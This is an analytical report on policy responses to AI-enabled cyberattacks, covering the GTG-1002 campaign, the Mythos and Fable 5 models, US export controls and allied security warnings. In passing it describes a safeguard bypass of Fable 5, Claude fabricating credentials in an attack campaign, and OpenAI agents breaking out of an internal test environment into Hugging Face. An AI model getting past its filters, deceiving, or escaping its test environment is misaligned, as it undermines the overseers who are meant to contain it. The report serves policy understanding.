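On 26 November 2025, 13 days after Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article about the campaign, which drew on an interview with Anthropic's Jacob Klein.

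The committee's chairmen attributed most of the details to Anthropic, including the 80 to 90% estimate, and mentioned that Claude had made up credentials. They still wrote that the incident "demonstrates" what a well-resourced state can do with American AI.

Members at the 17 December hearing asked more about Anthropic's safeguards than about its evidence, judging by CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*. Some pressed Anthropic's Logan Graham on why the company took two weeks to identify the attackers. Representative Seth Magaziner thought that a request for help finding "my vulnerabilities" should be flagged instantly. But defenders routinely make that request, a problem that came up again six months later over Claude Fable 5. Google's Royal Hansen told the committee that defenders had to use AI themselves to find and fix flaws.

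Practitioners were calmer. Andy Piazza of Palo Alto Networks told CyberScoop that AI was lowering the skill attackers needed but had not led to new kinds of attack. Much of the malware AI wrote came from published exploits, which most monitoring tools detect easily. CyberScoop also cited a KPMG survey in which seven in ten businesses spent at least 10% of their security budgets on AI-related threats, while only 38% saw AI-powered attacks as a major challenge for the next two to three years. Some businesses may have been spending on a threat they did not consider major, though "AI-related threats" could also include leaks from a company's own chatbots.

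### Bank meetings and a British test

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk, as Vicens reported for Reuters. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American response largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the global financial system. By May, banks were fixing scores of weaknesses in their systems.

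Concern about cyberattacks on banks predated Mythos. In a 2024 report cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the International Monetary Fund found that extreme losses from cyber incidents had quadrupled since 2017 and warned that attacks on financial institutions could threaten financial stability.

In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the House committee's staff on their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The staff therefore heard about the danger from the companies that built the models, although UK AISI had already published its first results for Mythos Preview.

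On 30 March, a week before Anthropic's announcement, Britain's NCSC reported that the best public models it tested could complete more than half of the attack on its simulated company network, up from almost nothing 18 months earlier. They did much worse at taking apart compiled software and managing several processes at once, and the NCSC noted that their attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. On 15 April its head, Richard Horne, wrote that AI would make it easier, faster and cheaper for attackers to exploit weaknesses, and would at first expose organizations that had neglected basic security. The NCSC also said that AI could ultimately benefit security if defenders adopted it at least as quickly as attackers did.

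### Release rules, dropped and revived

By early May, the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models after safety testing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs.

On 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on the subject. He said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Anthropic had cited its models' hacking abilities as a reason to protect that lead. Trump used the lead as a reason not to supervise the companies, so the arms-race narrative delayed a response to the danger Anthropic had described.

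The US president signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gives several departments 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to show such models to the government 30 days before release, but the order does not require them to obtain a license.

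The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, administers the tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in testing leading models before release. Officials with their own tests would no longer have to rely on a company's claims about what its model can do. But the tests are classified, so outsiders can't check the officials' conclusions either.

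The order also includes a defensive measure, a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). The clearinghouse addresses the slow patching that has limited the benefit of Project Glasswing.

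### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with filters against hacking requests, on 9 June. Amazon's researchers soon found a way to get restricted information out of it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about the bypass and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

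The next day, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. That evening the Commerce Department imposed the license requirement for foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

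Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* also reported that older Claude models and Chinese open-source models could do what the report described.

The dispute is about whether the bypass gave attackers any help they couldn't already get from other public models. For example, if Fable without filters could help with 100 kinds of attack and other public models could already help with 60 of them, a bypass would give attackers something new only if it unlocked some of the other 40. Anthropic and Moussouris thought Amazon's bypass added nothing new, and officials published no evidence that it did. Officials could reasonably worry that a trick that worked on easy requests would also work on harder ones, but they could have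 had someone test this before they acted.

### What part the hacking claims played

Anthropic's claims about Mythos helped bring about the suspension. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning how dangerous such a model could be, and now had to argue that this bypass unlocked nothing dangerous. Both claims may be true, but officials who believed the first had little reason to accept the second on the company's word.

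The hacking claims can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview on one of UK AISI's ranges, yet it stayed on the market. Several things set Anthropic apart:

- Officials had a report of a specific bypass in Fable 5.
- Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos and later added about 50 more. According to The Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan report that the firm may have been SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for the suspicion.
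- The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5.
- The company was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. White House adviser David Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

Semafor reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the bypass. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the account rests on a single source.

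The legal basis for the order suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could use the models as about the bypass. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. This concern also depends on the models being good at hacking, but it would apply even if Fable's filters were strong.

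The order was a sharp change of policy. In May 2025 the Trump administration had dropped a Biden-era rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* contrasts that position with the June order, which covered every foreign person in the world. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

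On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. At the end of the month it withdrew the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Anthropic added a stricter filter, which also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued the order, though they could have missed the weakness Amazon found. The public has only Anthropic's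 summary of their opinion.

James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, called the ban "irrelevant". He thought officials had overestimated the danger, partly because of company publicity. He also argued that export controls need real-world evidence of harm, which he said didn't exist for AI. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI admitted on 21 July, has since weakened that argument. Lewis was less skeptical of foreign claims. He wrote that China had announced two or three programs with "Mythos-like effects", but he gave no evidence that they worked.

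### The Five Eyes warning and how others read it

On 22 June, while Fable was still offline, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote. They went further than repeating companies' claims, saying they expected AI to exceed the industry's own expectations.

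The agencies cite no test, incident or intelligence to support their forecast. They may have secret evidence, since one signatory heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, but readers can't judge it. The agencies advise organizations to disconnect what doesn't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten control of accounts and rehearse for a break-in. They acknowledge that "these actions are not new". This advice needs much less support than the forecast, because organizations would benefit from following it even if AI stopped improving.

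Others made the agencies' warning more specific. CyberScoop wrote that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 to become widely available within the year, but their statement names no model and doesn't say what would happen within months. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House committee, said the statement underscored what the committee had repeatedly heard from "industry leaders", that China was "just months, if not now weeks, away" from matching American AI. The statement doesn't mention China. Garbarino added the race with China, though he too concluded that defenders should use American models to find flaws first.

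### Allies and China

Allied politicians reacted more strongly to the suspension of Fable than to the model's hacking ability. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". Both wanted their countries to depend less on American models.

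Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others access to GPS in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Similarly, an American step meant to keep hacking tools from rivals gave friendly countries a reason to build their own models.

China has mostly responded to these cases in public with denials or by discussing other subjects. Its embassy dismissed the attribution of GTG-1002 as unfounded. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, says that Chinese policymakers understood "AI safety" mainly as practical matters such as American chip restrictions, model registration and content control. For most of the preceding year, negotiations between the two governments had also centered on chips and computing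 power.

By July the American and Chinese governments were preparing a dialogue on AI governance, which Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* presented as a way to end the escalation. The article said the US government had restricted American models partly because it suspected that Chinese groups could use them to attack critical American infrastructure. On 8 September the NSA (2026) and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, meaning that they trained their own models on the American models' answers. Distillation could help a rival copy an American model's hacking skills, so the two subjects would be hard to discuss separately in the talks.

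### After the summer's break-ins

Officials first responded to the test break-ins by demanding explanations. For example, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and Senator Blunt Rochester wrote a letter about Meta. These officials had better evidence than Congress had in 2025, because the companies had admitted the break-ins and some victims had confirmed them.

Woodward and Rogoyski thought regulators had the wrong focus. Governments were concentrating on the terms on which companies release models to the public, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test. Fable's suspension and the 30-day preview in Trump's order both control who gets access to a finished model. Neither measure would have secured OpenAI's test environment or made its staff respond to the alarm in June.

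Governments also began to test more models themselves. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model launched a week earlier. They measured its hacking ability and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They had tested the closed American models with safeguards off, so they warned that the scores do not show how the models compare when ordinary customers use them.

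The NCSC's advice of 1 December 2026 had much stronger public evidence behind it than the Five Eyes warning, because it came out alongside UK AISI's results for the Zero Energy range. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC told organizations to patch within hours rather than days and to assume that any internet-facing system they can't patch, scan or monitor may already be compromised. The NCSC also advised them to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

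Zero Energy supports the warning better than it supports the individual remedies. UK AISI did not compare attacks on patched and unpatched copies of the network, or attacks with and without people watching it, so the test can't show how much patching or monitoring would help. The NCSC has good reasons to recommend both, based on years of ordinary break-ins. But many British businesses will be unable to meet its patching target, since they don't even have a policy of installing updates within two weeks.

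### The gap between practitioners and policymakers

Vicens wrote in Reuters on 20 May that early fears of Mythos were "looking overstated" a month after its release. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called the model a real advance but said the alarm had gone beyond what anyone knew about its effect in practice. Semgrep sells tools for finding flaws, so it partly competes with Mythos, but others with different interests agreed with him.

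One researcher with early access told Vicens that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months if not years. The hard part was checking the flaws, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. But the researcher found that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than older models, which lowers the skill a user needs. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the security company Halcyon, said that most threats still didn't rely on AI and that ransomware attacks were already taking less than an hour.

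This assessment has held up unevenly:

| What practitioners told Reuters in May | Evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Repairing flaws is harder than finding them | Strongly supported. By November, Anthropic knew of fixes for about 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported. |
| Mythos won't immediately enable attacks that were out of criminals' reach | Still consistent with the public record, though hidden attacks are possible. |
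| Comparable abilities had existed for some time | Partly wrong. Epoch AI found in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly in building exploits. |
| The cost and difficulty of running such models will soon stop being a barrier | Largely supported. In July an open-weight model completed UK AISI's undefended range, and by December breaking into Zero Energy typically cost $168. |

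The practitioners were right about the immediate harm and the shortage of repairs, but an official who relied on them to predict what AI would soon be able to do would have been badly prepared, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within two months. Evans' complaint about what was known in May is still fair, since the later attack doesn't show that officials had good evidence at the time.

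The Five Eyes agencies and the NCSC recommended roughly what security practitioners had wanted for years. Governments and practitioners disagreed mainly over controlling access to models. Moussouris and other security experts thought Washington was taking a useful tool away from defenders.

### Did company claims persuade governments?

Governments may have come to believe that AI favors attackers because of vendors' claims, or because the models were getting better, which could also have prompted those claims. Both explanations fit the fact that officials became alarmed after companies published alarming claims. The evidence that officials cited helps to distinguish between the two.

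| Officials | Evidence cited in public | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, November 2025 | Anthropic's report and an article about the campaign | Testimony |
| NCSC, March and April 2026 | Tests on a simulated network | AI for defense, better basic security |
| Commerce Department, June 2026 | None at the time; it acted after a private report from Amazon | Licenses for foreign access |
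| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | None | Faster patching, less exposure |
| NCSC, December 2026 | UK AISI's test | Patching within hours, less exposure |

Britain offers the best evidence against the claim that company marketing alone made governments worry. The NCSC had test results before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so that announcement can't have caused its concern, although earlier company reports may have contributed. Officials would probably have become worried without any marketing, though perhaps more slowly. The belief that hacking favors the attacker also predates these companies' models. Slayton found in 2017 that most policymakers held it.

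Some officials described a dangerous transition rather than a lasting advantage for attackers. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that AI speeds up attacks but would also improve defense "over time," and Horne expected the early damage to fall on the careless.

Unlike Booz Allen, none of these governments called for more offensive hacking in their responses. Officials mostly concluded that organizations should patch faster, and U.S. officials added that foreigners should have less access. However, these public statements are weak evidence about secret programs, because a government that wanted better offensive tools would be unlikely to say so in advice to hospitals and banks. The NSA, which pressed for export controls, also hacks foreign targets.

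Companies had a clearer effect on the timing and target of decisions. The House committee called its hearing because of Anthropic's report, and Commerce acted a day after Jassy's call. Garbarino said his committee had heard from industry that China was about to catch up, so companies also seem to have shaped that belief.

Officials did not believe every company equally. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was attacking its support for regulation in general, a month before it published the GTG-1002 report. In June 2026 he defended the order against Fable 5, calling the bypass serious and Amazon, which had found it, highly credible. He may have been right to trust Amazon more. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning put its own money at risk,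 whereas Anthropic's warnings had also advertised its product. But a company that warns against its own interest can still be wrong about how much a bypass lets an attacker do.
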